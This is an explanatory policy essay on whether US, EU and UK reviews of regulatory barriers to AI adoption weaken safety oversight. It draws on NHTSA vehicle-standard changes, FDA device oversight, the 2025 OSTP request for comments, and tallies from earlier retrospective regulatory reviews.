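# Do government reviews of barriers to AI adoption weaken safety oversight? Evidence from past reviews, medical AI and driverless vehicles

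## What these reviews are, and what counts as a safety rule

Governments that want companies, hospitals and public bodies to use artificial intelligence (AI) have begun asking which existing rules stand in the way. Officials invite industry and the public to name the laws, regulations and forms that slow adoption, and agencies then repeal, rewrite, delay or waive some of them. The United States began a review across its federal government in 2025, and Britain and the European Union have run their own. Supporters expect these reviews to remove obsolete text and pointless forms, while sceptics expect them to remove protections for patients and road users as well. Whether a review weakens safety oversight depends on what it removes, which is hard to tell from the outside.

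Two cuts by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates motor vehicle safety, are useful examples. In June 2026 it deleted a paragraph from its standard on how far a steering column may move back towards the driver in a frontal crash. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 204; Steering Control Rearward Displacement* (2026), the paragraph applied only to vehicles built before September 1, 1991, so no carmaker has had to design a new model around it for about 35 years.

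The other cut, in April 2025, reduced crash reporting. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which dates from 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance (systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises at all times). According to *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, a statement by the American product-testing and advocacy group Consumer Reports, makers of Level 2 cars no longer have to report a crash merely because the car needed towing. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

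NHTSA presented both cuts as the removal of unnecessary requirements. Deleting the steering-column requirement changed neither driving on the road nor the information NHTSA collected. After the reporting change, however, the agency was no longer automatically notified of one class of crash.

### Barrier reviews and retrospective reviews

In a barrier review, a government identifies existing rules that hinder a particular technology or industry, with a view to changing them. The American example is OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. OSTP did not ask which rules are too weak, though a patients' group could still raise this in its reply. The firms that bear the cost of compliance have the most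 reason to respond.

*Reexamining Regulations* (2007), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, defines a retrospective review as any assessment of an existing regulation that is mainly meant to determine one or more of three things: whether the rule achieved its expected results, whether the agency should keep, amend or rescind it, and whether its actual costs and benefits match the original estimates. Officials at the nine agencies GAO examined said that most reviews were mainly meant to assess how effectively a rule was implemented, although some aimed to reduce burdens. Some reviews led to amendments or new guidance, while others led to a decision to study the matter further or confirmed that the rule worked.

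A retrospective review can also lead to a stricter rule. In *Executive Order 13563* (2011), President Obama told agencies to look for rules that might be "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome", and to expand or repeal them as the evidence warranted. In a barrier review, an agency asks only what gets in the way of a product, so it will seldom hear about insufficient rules.

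In practice, these kinds of review overlap. In its 2021 recommendations, *Periodic Retrospective Review*, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists complaints, waiver requests and petitions for repeal among the reasons to review a rule more often. A complaint from a barrier review can therefore lead to a proper retrospective review, if someone then examines what the rule has achieved. ACUS also warned that reviews take staff time away from other regulatory work. This matters for a small safety agency, where the same people may be responsible for writing new standards and cutting back old ones.

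### Protective rules, safety reports and paperwork

Sorting rules into three categories works better than the split between safety rules and paperwork that is common in public argument about these reviews. Each of the three categories has an example that the two-way split misclassifies.

A *protective rule* itself requires a safe design, test, performance level or practice. One example is NHTSA's first roof-strength standard for cars, which took effect in September 1973. The agency deleted it in June 2026, but the roof requirement for new cars stayed the same. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026) explains that an upgraded standard had already replaced it, with full compliance due by model year 2016. On the two-box view, the deletion still counts as the loss of a safety rule.

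A *safety reporting rule* makes firms tell the regulator about crashes, malfunctions or injuries. It does not make any product safer by itself, so its value lies in what the regulator does next, such as opening an investigation or pressing for a recall. The Standing General Order is one such rule. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice seeking renewed approval for the order, calls the crashes that companies must report "a primary source of information regarding potential defects" in these systems and credits the Level 2 reports with informing numerous investigations. The two-box view would class the order as a form that companies fill in.

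*Paperwork* means forms, duplicate filings and obsolete text whose removal changes neither what firms must do for safety nor what the regulator learns. When NHTSA introduces a demanding new standard, it often lets carmakers phase it in, with a rising percentage of vehicles complying each model year, and makes them report their progress. *Removing Obsolete Directives From Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2026) deleted eleven sets of these reporting requirements, on subjects from advanced air bags to rear visibility, because they concerned only vehicles from past years. Nobody commented on the proposal. The agency lost no information, although a list of deleted requirements on air bags, stability control and roof strength would look alarming in a headline. During the phase-ins, however, NHTSA learned from these reports how fast protection was spreading through the fleet, so the class a requirement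 belongs to can change with time.

A requirement's class depends on whether removing it would let a firm build, sell or operate something less safe, and whether the regulator would stop receiving information it now receives. The requirement's wording does not settle this. If removing it would have neither effect, it counts as paperwork.

American law does not sort requirements this way. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency needs approval before it can collect information from ten or more people or firms outside the federal government, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* explains. The legal term "collection of information" covers both crash reports and application forms. NHTSA must therefore estimate how many hours industry spends on its crash reports each year (19,208 at the latest count), and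 any reduction appears as a saving. As a safeguard, the approving office must decide whether the collection is necessary for the agency to do its job properly, according to ACUS's guide to the statute, *Paperwork Reduction Act*. But the hours total does not measure what the agency would miss without the information.

A single document can also mix the classes, which makes tallies of "rules removed" hard to interpret. The steering-column rule of June 2026 deleted the dead paragraph, but it also exempted from the whole steering-column standard any vehicle that its maker certifies to the frontal-crash requirements of another standard, No. 208. NHTSA reasoned that those requirements already ensure that the column cannot move far. The only commenter, the carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, agreed. The reasoning may well be right, but it is a testable engineering judgement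 about a live protective rule, whereas deleting the 1991 paragraph required only checking a date. NHTSA described the package as the removal of "duplicative requirements and obsolete regulatory text", which is accurate but incomplete. The rule was one of 14 final rules that the agency published that day, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a survey by the law firm Covington.

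The crash-report changes were mixed in the same way. Besides the change on towed cars, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes to report and, in most cases, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Those two requirements were almost purely paperwork.

### Checking before sale and policing afterwards

The effect of cutting a rule also depends on the oversight system it belongs to. The United States oversees medical devices and motor vehicles in nearly opposite ways.

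The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, and sorts them by risk. It checks most medium-risk devices before they can be sold (premarket review), usually through the 510(k) process, named after the section of the statute that created it. The maker submits a file to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Because the comparison is with an older product, 510(k) clearance requires less of a maker than the full approval FDA demands for the riskiest devices, but FDA can still refuse it. Once a device is in use, manufacturers and importers must file medical device reports electronically, and a firm that wants relief from filing individual reports must ask in writing and get FDA's approval (FDA, 2021).

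By contrast, the government does not approve car models before they go on sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover matters such as brakes, roofs and air bags, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply. NHTSA acts after cars go on sale, through compliance tests, defect investigations and recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must report it to the agency.

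In 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, describes the episode. When oversight relies on recalls, faults like this are discovered on public roads.

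The vehicle standards mostly concern the car, and so far they include no test of how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. An ADS does all the driving within set conditions, without a human driver. NHTSA told Bloomberg that it wants to write requirements for driving performance, but in July 2026 it was still preparing to ask for comments. In the meantime, crash reports, complaints and investigations provide most of the safety checks that premarket review would provide for a medical device. Losing a report therefore weakens oversight more for vehicles than it would in a system with a strong check before sale. For medical devices, the greater risk is a change that lets a product skip premarket review.

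Driverless trucks also fall under the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates the companies that run commercial trucks and buses, along with their drivers. These trucks must meet both NHTSA's vehicle standards and FMCSA's operating rules, many of which assume a person is in the cab.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, reviews all these agencies' significant draft rules before the agencies publish them. It also approves collections of information under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so it is involved in both protective rules and safety reports. The budget office did not review the steering-column rule because the rule fell short of the threshold for a "significant" action.

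### What weaker oversight means

A review weakens oversight if it leads to any of these:

- **Less required protection.** An agency repeals or loosens a protective rule, or exempts a product from it, and no other requirement covers the same danger as well.
- **Less information reaching the regulator.** The towed Level 2 cars are the plain case.
- **Fewer products under review.** An agency narrows what counts as a medical device, or announces that it will not enforce a requirement that still applies in law. Software that advises doctors can then reach them without an FDA check.
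- **Later protection.** The rule survives but its deadline moves. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release, announced a proposal to give major carmakers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet a new standard for automatic braking. NHTSA's reason was that current systems still struggle at high speed and in low light. That may justify the delay, but cars sold in those two years will not have to meet the standard.

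The four changes above concern rules and information. They can show that oversight is weaker, but not that anyone gets hurt, which is a question for injury and crash figures. If an AI system drives or diagnoses better than the person it replaces, a change that brings it into use sooner may save lives even if the regulator has less information. Oversight can also stay intact on paper while an understaffed agency fails to carry it out.

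There is little reason to fear that these reviews weaken safety oversight if most of what they remove resembles the 1991 paragraph and the expired phase-in reports. Deleting a rule is also of little concern if its replacement is at least as strict, as is dropping a report if the agency gets the same information another way. Agencies' refusals to drop requirements also count against the worry. In 2026, for example, a commenter asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 crash reports altogether, and NHTSA declined because it considered the reports necessary for safety oversight.

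New protections from the same programme would be stronger evidence still, and NHTSA's plans for automated driving are the best candidate. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles, with tests to measure them, before the end of President Trump's term. He said the aim for the rule that requires a brake pedal is to keep the same performance requirements and drop the design restrictions. If NHTSA does both, driverless cars will face more federal safety requirements than they do today. However, Claims Journal reported that the agency had already proposed removing the pedal mandate in June 2026 but had not yet requested comments on the new driving tests.

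Outcome data could also settle some of the argument. If crashes or device injuries did not rise after a rule was removed, relative to comparable products still subject to it, the rule probably had little effect. This test fails if the change reduced reporting requirements, because reported crashes will then fall whether or not the roads are safer.

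## How a review turns complaints into rule changes

Only a court, Congress or the agency that issued a federal rule can undo it, so a company cannot get a rule changed just by complaining to the White House. In the American review of AI rules, the White House set the aim, its science office collected complaints, and the agencies had to decide what to do about them. Nobody has to produce evidence about safety in the early steps. When the agencies decide, the law requires them to give reasons for some kinds of change but hardly any for others.

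### The political instruction

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", the White House gave two offices overlapping jobs. The Office of Science and Technology Policy was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, then work with agencies to take "appropriate action". The Office of Management and Budget was to work with every agency to identify, revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI, including guidance documents, memoranda and agreements between agencies. This work falls under a January 2025 executive order on deregulation, which also told agencies to find ten existing rules to remove for each new one.

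At this stage, nobody had to show that a rule was failing or that people would be as safe without it. Much depends on the word "unnecessarily", which the White House did not define. Elsewhere, the plan attributes slow AI adoption in sectors such as health care to distrust of the technology and complex regulation, but also to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, agencies could remove some barriers only by writing more standards.

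The White House plan also called for a review of every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had opened under the previous administration, and of the agency's final orders and consent decrees, so that the government could seek to change any that unduly burden AI. An order against a single firm is not a rule, so a count of repealed rules would not include orders that were relaxed.

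### The call for nominations

OSTP published its request for information on September 26, 2025, and gave the public until October 27 to reply. It sorted barriers into five kinds:

1. **Regulatory mismatch.** A rule assumes that a person does the work, for example by requiring constant human supervision. OSTP thought agencies could often meet the rule's goal in another way, through waivers or pilot programmes.
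2. **Structural incompatibility.** The law leaves an agency no room to adapt, as when a statute requires a human decision-maker. Congress may then have to act.
3. **Lack of clarity.** Existing law probably covers AI, but no agency has explained how. An employer may know that discrimination law applies to its hiring software without knowing which tests would satisfy the regulator.
4. **Direct hindrance.** The rule targets AI itself. OSTP's example was guidance that stops federal staff from using AI on their work computers.
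5. **Organisational factors.** No rule stands in the way, but agency staff may not know that they have the power to grant a waiver.

Rules that require human supervision are usually protective, so the first kind of barrier consists largely of protections. OSTP said it was especially interested in regulations that serve important purposes but rest on assumptions that do not suit AI, so expired phase-in reports and other obsolete text were not the main target.

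OSTP also wrote that realising AI's benefits "cannot be done through complete de-regulation", because the public needs to trust the technology before using it. One of its six questions was how to change an unsuitable regime while preserving its objectives. Agencies that took this question seriously would replace each protection with one that works for machines. In the other questions, OSTP asked which rules stood in the way (cited by number where possible), which AI uses they blocked, and what waivers, guidance or organisational changes would help. It did not ask what harm a rule prevents or how often.

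### What people sent in

OSTP received 793 comments, according to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reported that many industry groups and some think tanks wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, speed up permits for data centres and rely on existing standards instead of writing new ones. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, commended OSTP and strongly supported the Action Plan.

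Five of the submissions illustrate the range of respondents. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) wrote *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* for a research centre that argues for light regulation and takes money from companies, among other donors. The Alliance for the Future (2025) campaigns for faster AI development. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025) is a letter on behalf of nearly 5,000 health care organisations. Public Citizen (2025) is a consumer group with more than a million members and supporters. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* comes from a privacy group that works on civil liberties.

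| Submission | Rules named | Request | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits and colleagues | Vehicle standards for brakes and theft protection; pilot certification; FDA premarket approval | Performance tests, waivers and pilot programmes | Protective |
| American Hospital Association | Reports of health-data breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | End them | Reporting (of breaches, not injuries) |
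| American Hospital Association | A proposed cybersecurity rule; separate storage of addiction-treatment records | Make the rule voluntary; end the separation | Protective |
| Alliance for the Future | No federal safety rule by name; state AI laws, data-sharing rules, procurement, data-centre permits | One national framework, faster approvals | Mostly outside the three classes |
| Public Citizen | Consumer, civil-rights, environmental, children's privacy and securities laws | Keep them all; add testing before release and independent audits | Protective |
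| EPIC | None | Withdraw the request | None |

Almost none of the complaints are about paperwork. The closest is the Alliance's complaint that agencies have issued overlapping guidance on AI. The Alliance also wanted agencies to update rules "written before AI existed" in areas like health and energy, but it cited no specific rules, so they can't be classified.

Fruits and colleagues were far more specific. They pointed out that the federal brake standard requires a foot control, and that aviation rules require the pilot to have a medical certificate, which makes no sense for software. They wanted to keep safety requirements, but a car without a steering wheel would meet them by showing that it can keep its lane, avoid obstacles and respond to traffic signals. For diagnostic software that keeps learning, they suggested that FDA approve the maker's procedures for testing and monitoring updates,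 rather than a fixed product as it does now. This could work, but if an agency drops the old requirement before it has a working performance test, the vehicle or device won't have to meet either.

They argue more broadly for waiting. A regulator who writes a detailed rule before seeing a technology in use may well write the wrong one, which is then hard to undo. They cite a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight that barred safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, and they credit it with helping a commercial space industry grow.

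The spaceflight precedent is weaker support for waiting to regulate AI than it looks. Companies had to tell passengers the risks in writing and get their consent, and the Federal Aviation Administration continued to license launches, investigate accidents and enforce safety standards for the general public. Pedestrians have not consented to the risks of driverless cars. Waiting also helps only if the regulator learns something in the meantime, so a government that waits while cutting crash reports loses the main benefit.

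The hospitals' letter mixes sound technical objections with self-interest. The proposed cybersecurity rule would have required hospitals to restore their systems within 72 hours of an attack. The association replied that this is not feasible, and that a fixed deadline could push hospitals to reconnect before they have contained the damage. The health department could check that safety argument. The association's case against reporting small breaches is weaker, because in the same letter it used breach reports to argue that outside vendors, not hospitals, are the main weak point.

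### Who nominates rules

Critics of these reviews expect the nominations to be lopsided. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. A carmaker, for example, knows what a standard costs it, but the people the standard will save don't know who they are.

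There is some evidence that these reviews favor business. Three days after OSTP published its request, the law firm Crowell & Moring alerted its clients to it in *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules* (2025), while future crash victims get no such alert. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined almost 1,700 comments on federal rules and found that agencies appeared to alter their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. Those comments were on specific draft rules, however, and a general call for complaints may work differently.

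Groups that speak for the people whom rules protect do respond to these reviews, though, so it is too simple to say that the protected stay silent. Public Citizen and EPIC both filed comments, and Axios reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked OSTP to reaffirm civil rights law and require independent audits of high-risk AI systems. Firms that bear the costs of regulation sometimes want more of it too, provided it applies to somebody else. The hospitals asked that a clinician review every recommendation by an insurer to deny care, and that AI vendors meet the same privacy and security standards as hospitals.

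The two sides differed more in how precise they were. Fruits and colleagues cited vehicle standards by number and gave a reason why each one blocks a driverless car. Public Citizen defended statutes such as the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, but did not mention vehicle standards or medical device rules. EPIC wrote about product, drug and airline safety in general terms. So one of these five submissions makes a detailed case against the brake standard, and none makes a case for it. Five comments out of 793 cannot show how common this imbalance was, but it is a more plausible kind of bias than one side staying silent, because groups that work on AI and civil liberties are not usually experts on brakes.

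EPIC also objected that the question was one-sided. It argued that because most regulations predate modern AI, the government should also look for gaps in protection.

### Sorting the complaints

After the deadline, the decisions were up to OSTP, the budget office and the agencies. OSTP did not say how it would choose among the complaints, and it had warned in its notice that it would not respond to individual submissions.

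As of early December 2026, more than a year after comments closed, OSTP appears not to have published a list of the rules it took up with agencies or those it decided to leave alone. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a particular rule change back to a particular complaint, or tell whether officials rejected the dangerous suggestions. Complainants would have learned more by formally petitioning an agency, because American law entitles petitioners to at least a brief statement of why the agency refused.

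Some of the best-known changes did not come from the OSTP request. NHTSA stopped automatic reporting of towed Level 2 cars in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan and five months before OSTP asked for nominations. When the comment period closed, Axios wrote that the administration's preference for deregulation had been clear before the comments arrived. Agencies can also issue their own, narrower requests, as NHTSA has done for "vestigial" vehicle standards. The OSTP request may therefore have mattered less as a source of ideas than as support for changes officials already wanted.

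Congress could still get an explanation. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies and the White House's ties to industry among the subjects lawmakers have promised to investigate.

### Making the change, and justifying it

Defenders of barrier reviews reply that a biased list of nominations does little harm, because nominating a rule does not repeal it. To repeal or amend a regulation, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments, answer the important ones and give its reasons. A court can strike down the change if the reasoning is poor.

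In 1981 NHTSA dropped a requirement that new cars have automatic seat belts or air bags, and the insurer State Farm sued. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 1983, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the leading case on rescinding rules. The Court found that NHTSA had never considered requiring air bags alone and had been too quick to dismiss the benefits of automatic belts. Since then, an agency that rescinds a rule has had to supply a reasoned analysis, much as it would for a new one. By statute, vehicle standards must also meet the need for motor vehicle safety.

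This protection has gaps. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that an agency needs good reasons for a new policy but does not have to prove that it is better than the old one. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, and to skip public comment wherever the "good cause" exception allowed it. Courts also review a repeal only if somebody sues. In the air bag case an insurer sued, and insurers pay when people get hurt in crashes. Not every protective rule has a wealthy company with a financial reason to defend it.

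Officials increasingly use AI in rulemaking, too. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that this could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. A court reviewing a decision would ask the agency to do both.

The duty to justify is much weaker when the agency leaves the regulation in place. It can usually issue guidance without taking comments first. If it decides not to enforce a requirement, courts presume that they cannot review the decision, a rule the Supreme Court established in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about FDA's refusal to take enforcement action. So the reply from law is strongest for the repeal of a vehicle standard and weakest for a notice that FDA will not enforce a requirement on some kind of software.

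The terms of a waiver depend on the statute that allows it. Fruits and colleagues note that an exemption from the vehicle standards requires at least the same level of safety as the standard, which is arguably a harder test than the one for repeal. They also complain that the process is slow. The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply through OSTP for temporary waivers of federal rules in general. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The bill would give OSTP, which now only collects complaints, a part in deciding them.

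Doing nothing is easiest for an agency, because it can ignore a complaint sent to OSTP without giving reasons or evidence, whether the complaint is foolish or correctly identifies a rule that keeps a safer product off the market.

### The state-law review, Europe and Britain

President Trump ordered a separate review of state AI laws on December 11, 2025. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, he told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation listing "onerous" state laws, and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Commerce was to choose laws based on how burdensome they were and whether they conflicted with federal policy, not how little protection they gave. In *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen expected the list to include requirements for bias testing, impact assessments and transparency. Trump exempted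 child safety laws from the effort to override state laws.

This review was supposed to produce a public list, unlike the federal one. The list was due on March 11, 2026, along with FTC guidance and new conditions on states' broadband funding, but none of the three had appeared by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Publishing the list would not repeal any state laws, which stay in force until a court or Congress overrides them.

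In June, a bipartisan group in the House proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). ABC News reported the same month that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The dispute continued at the end of November, when EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

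The European Commission asked for evidence on how to simplify the EU's digital laws in the autumn of 2025, and that November it proposed a package called the digital omnibus. The package would affect AI safety mainly by postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission made separate proposals on medical devices. The European Parliament and the member governments must both approve any changes, which therefore get a political debate that an American agency's guidance does not. However, unlike NHTSA, legislators do not have to give a court their reasons.

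Britain's government opened its own call for evidence in October 2025, on a proposed "AI Growth Lab". Officials asked which rules hold back AI, and suggested suspending or modifying particular requirements for a limited time while regulators supervise the companies taking part. Ministers cannot suspend an Act of Parliament alone, so a general power to do this needs legislation. The design has an advantage over permanent repeal because the old rule returns by default if the trial goes badly, and the regulator watches what happens without it.

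## What past reviews removed: the counts

OSTP has not published the outcome of the 793 comments it received, so the best evidence about what reviews remove comes from earlier reviews. Every American president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to re-examine existing rules, and auditors and academics have counted the results several times.

Their counts are a decent guide to how much reviewing agencies do and what prompts it, but a poor guide to safety. None of the counts separates protective rules, safety reports and paperwork, and most do not show whether a change made a rule stricter or looser. A few repeals can therefore remove more protection than a long list of repeals that consists largely of obsolete text.

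### Timetables and complaints

The largest tally comes from GAO's 2007 audit, in which nine agencies reported completing more than 1,300 reviews between 2001 and 2006. Many had little to do with safety. The Department of Agriculture accounted for at least 531, and more than 300 of those came from one service that handles farm product marketing. The Department of Transportation reported at least 488, mostly because it had decided to review all its rules in ten years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, completed four.

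When a law or executive order required the review, the agency usually left the rule alone. The main requirement of this kind, in the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, makes agencies review within ten years any rule that weighs heavily on many small businesses. The farm-marketing service did 11 of these reviews and changed none of the rules, in nine cases because it had already amended them "numerous times".

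Officials told GAO that reviews they chose to do, often after a petition or an accident, led to changes more often than required reviews did. That is plausible, but the evidence overstates how often they did. Agencies kept poor records of these reviews and often reported no result if the rule stayed the same, so a review that confirmed a rule was working could go uncounted.

About 270 of the reviews came from a process similar to a barrier review. Between 2001 and 2004, the White House budget office invited the public to nominate rules for reform, and agencies then looked into the nominations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did 116 of these reviews, the Department of Transportation 61 and the Department of Labor 42. *Learning from Experience* (Aldy 2014), a history of regulatory reviews written for ACUS, records 71 suggestions in the 2001 round and more than 300 in 2002. Agencies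 set out to revise about 100 rules based on these suggestions. GAO did not report how many of the 270 reviews loosened a rule, so the closest American precedent for the AI review has no usable safety record.

One mandated review did produce a lot of change. Since 1996 the law has required bank regulators to search every ten years for rules that are outdated, unnecessary or unduly burdensome. By 2005 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had made at least four rule changes as a result, and it and the other bank regulators had sent Congress more than 180 proposals for regulatory relief. The small-business reviews also aim to reduce burdens, but agencies must weigh several other factors, including whether the rule is still needed. Agencies probably find more burdens when they look only for burdens, though this is only one case, from banking.

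GAO's audit also describes a barrier worth removing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a standard for mechanical presses that start automatically once a sensor detects no hand in the danger zone. It required an outside body approved by OSHA to validate each system. Since the standard took effect in 1988, no outside body had applied for approval, so companies could not use the technology. OSHA was considering a revised standard that it expected to improve both safety and productivity. A count of "rules relaxed" would treat this change the same as the loss of a real protection.

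Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, compiled the laws that require repeated reviews and interviewed staff at several agencies and at the White House office that oversees regulation. Every agency said that periodic reviews had sometimes led to real improvements, but many interviewees doubted the value of the small-business reviews, and some described them as a box to tick. OSHA was still working through its first round of these reviews four decades after the law requiring them passed, and said they had mostly changed its guidance and enforcement policies. Bennear and Wiener did not count outcomes, so their study does not show what share of rules were cut, clarified or strengthened.

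### Changes outside any formal review

Agencies also often revise their rules without being told to. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) traced 183 original rules at three agencies through decades of amendments. The rules were OSHA's safety and health standards, the Federal Communications Commission's broadcasting rules, and those of two EPA programmes, one on toxic air pollution and one that makes manufacturers test chemicals. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once, making 462 revisions in all. More than 99% of these revisions appeared unrelated to a formal review ordered by Congress or a president.

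In most cases the agency gave no outside reason for the change. The most common outside reason was pressure from interest groups, and in the chemical-testing programme nearly all the requests came from the manufacturers. Companies can therefore complain about a rule without a barrier review. This is a reason not to blame such reviews for every later change, or credit them with much of the tidying up.

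Wagner and colleagues know more about the rules they counted than most of the other counters do. For example, OSHA's standards are protective rules, and the chemical-testing rules exist largely to produce safety information. But the researchers did not record whether each revision strengthened or weakened the rule. They sorted revisions only by the agency's label, the trigger and the chance for public comment.

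The labels on rule changes are unreliable. OSHA once changed "should" to "shall" in a standard on concrete construction and described the change as fixing a technical error, although it apparently turned advice into a legal requirement. Another OSHA "correction" withdrew permission to use disposable respirators in work with asbestos. Both changes made workers safer, at least on paper, but someone reading only the titles would have counted them as corrections of typing mistakes. A change that weakened a rule could be miscounted in the same way.

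### The Obama reviews

President Obama's 2011 order allowed agencies to expand rules as well as cut them, which makes his programme a useful comparison for a barrier review. In 2012, however, he ordered agencies to prioritise changes that would save money or reduce paperwork while still protecting health and safety.

In 2014 GAO examined the results of reviews at 22 agencies, which had planned 665 and finished 246 by the end of August 2013. In 225 of those the agency changed the text of its regulations, in 18 it did something else, such as revising guidance, and in three it decided to do nothing. The mandated reviews in the earlier audit had almost the opposite results. One reason is that the 22 agencies chose which rules to review and tended to pick ones they already meant to change.

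GAO sorted the 246 reviews by the results agencies expected. Many agencies listed more than one result, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Expected result | Reviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More effective rule | 112 (46%) | Locomotive safety standards brought up to current practice in electronics |
| Less burden | 99 (40%) | No income test for renewing some commercial fishing permits |
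| Clearer text or administrative change | 93 (38%) | New procedures for a summer work programme for foreign visitors |
| Change to match a new statute | 44 (18%) | Updated energy standards for new federal buildings |

The table does not show whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker. A more effective rule might demand more of a company, or get the same result with less effort. GAO also relied on the agencies' descriptions and did not check whether the expected results occurred.

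A safety loss would be easiest to miss in the "less burden" row. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes FDA, dropped a requirement that hospital staff other than doctors have special training before giving blood transfusions or intravenous medicines. The rule was protective, but the department counted its removal as burden reduction in a package worth more than $5 billion over five years. Hospitals still had to follow state law and their own medical policies when giving transfusions, so patients may have lost no protection. Finding out would require comparing those policies with the old federal requirement, which GAO's count does not do.

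Savings figures are no better as a guide to safety, since changes that affect protection differently all count as savings. Aldy lists a Labor Department rule, expected to save about $2.5 billion over five years, that brought American labels for hazardous chemicals into line with an international system. OSHA also expected the clearer labels to prevent dozens of deaths a year, so the rule appears to have strengthened protection. Another proposal, worth an estimated $1.7 billion a year, would spare truck drivers from filing inspection reports when they found no defects. That would remove little more than paperwork, provided drivers keep inspecting their trucks.

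Brookings, a Washington think tank, also tracked the programme. In July 2016 agencies listed 459 projects, mostly different from the ones GAO had studied, and 238 had become final rules by April 2017. About 14% of those were "major", which usually means an economic effect above $100 million a year, compared with 2% of all rules. Another 68% fell into a lower category of significant rules, compared with 12% of all rules. This suggests that the later Obama reviews were not mainly deleting obsolete text, because such deletions seldom qualify as significant. For example, NHTSA's 2026 steering-column change was not classed as significant.

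Brookings describes one repeal that would look worrying in a list. EPA stopped requiring petrol stations to capture the vapours that escape when drivers refuel, because equipment in newer cars already captured them. As with the old roof-strength standard, a newer protection had made an older one unnecessary. The agency expected the change to save $87 million a year, and only 30 people or groups commented.

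Some conservative critics made the opposite complaint, that the Obama programme had added costs, including about $16 billion in a single batch in 2016, by passing off new requirements as reviews of old ones. Brookings concluded that it could not tell from its data whether they were right. If they were, the programme may have strengthened more rules than its name suggests, but nobody has published a count.

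It is also hard to know what the reviews caused. Aldy examined 37 projects, taking the first five on the lists of seven large agencies and the only two from the Justice Department. Agencies had issued final rules on 25 of them by September 2014. Only 14 of those rules mentioned the review programme in their text, so agencies had probably started work on some of them before adding them to the list. Brookings estimated that the programme accounted for at most 3.6% of all federal rulemaking. That upper limit assumes that a rule came out of every one of the 800 projects that the White House budget office said agencies had completed.

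### Two for one

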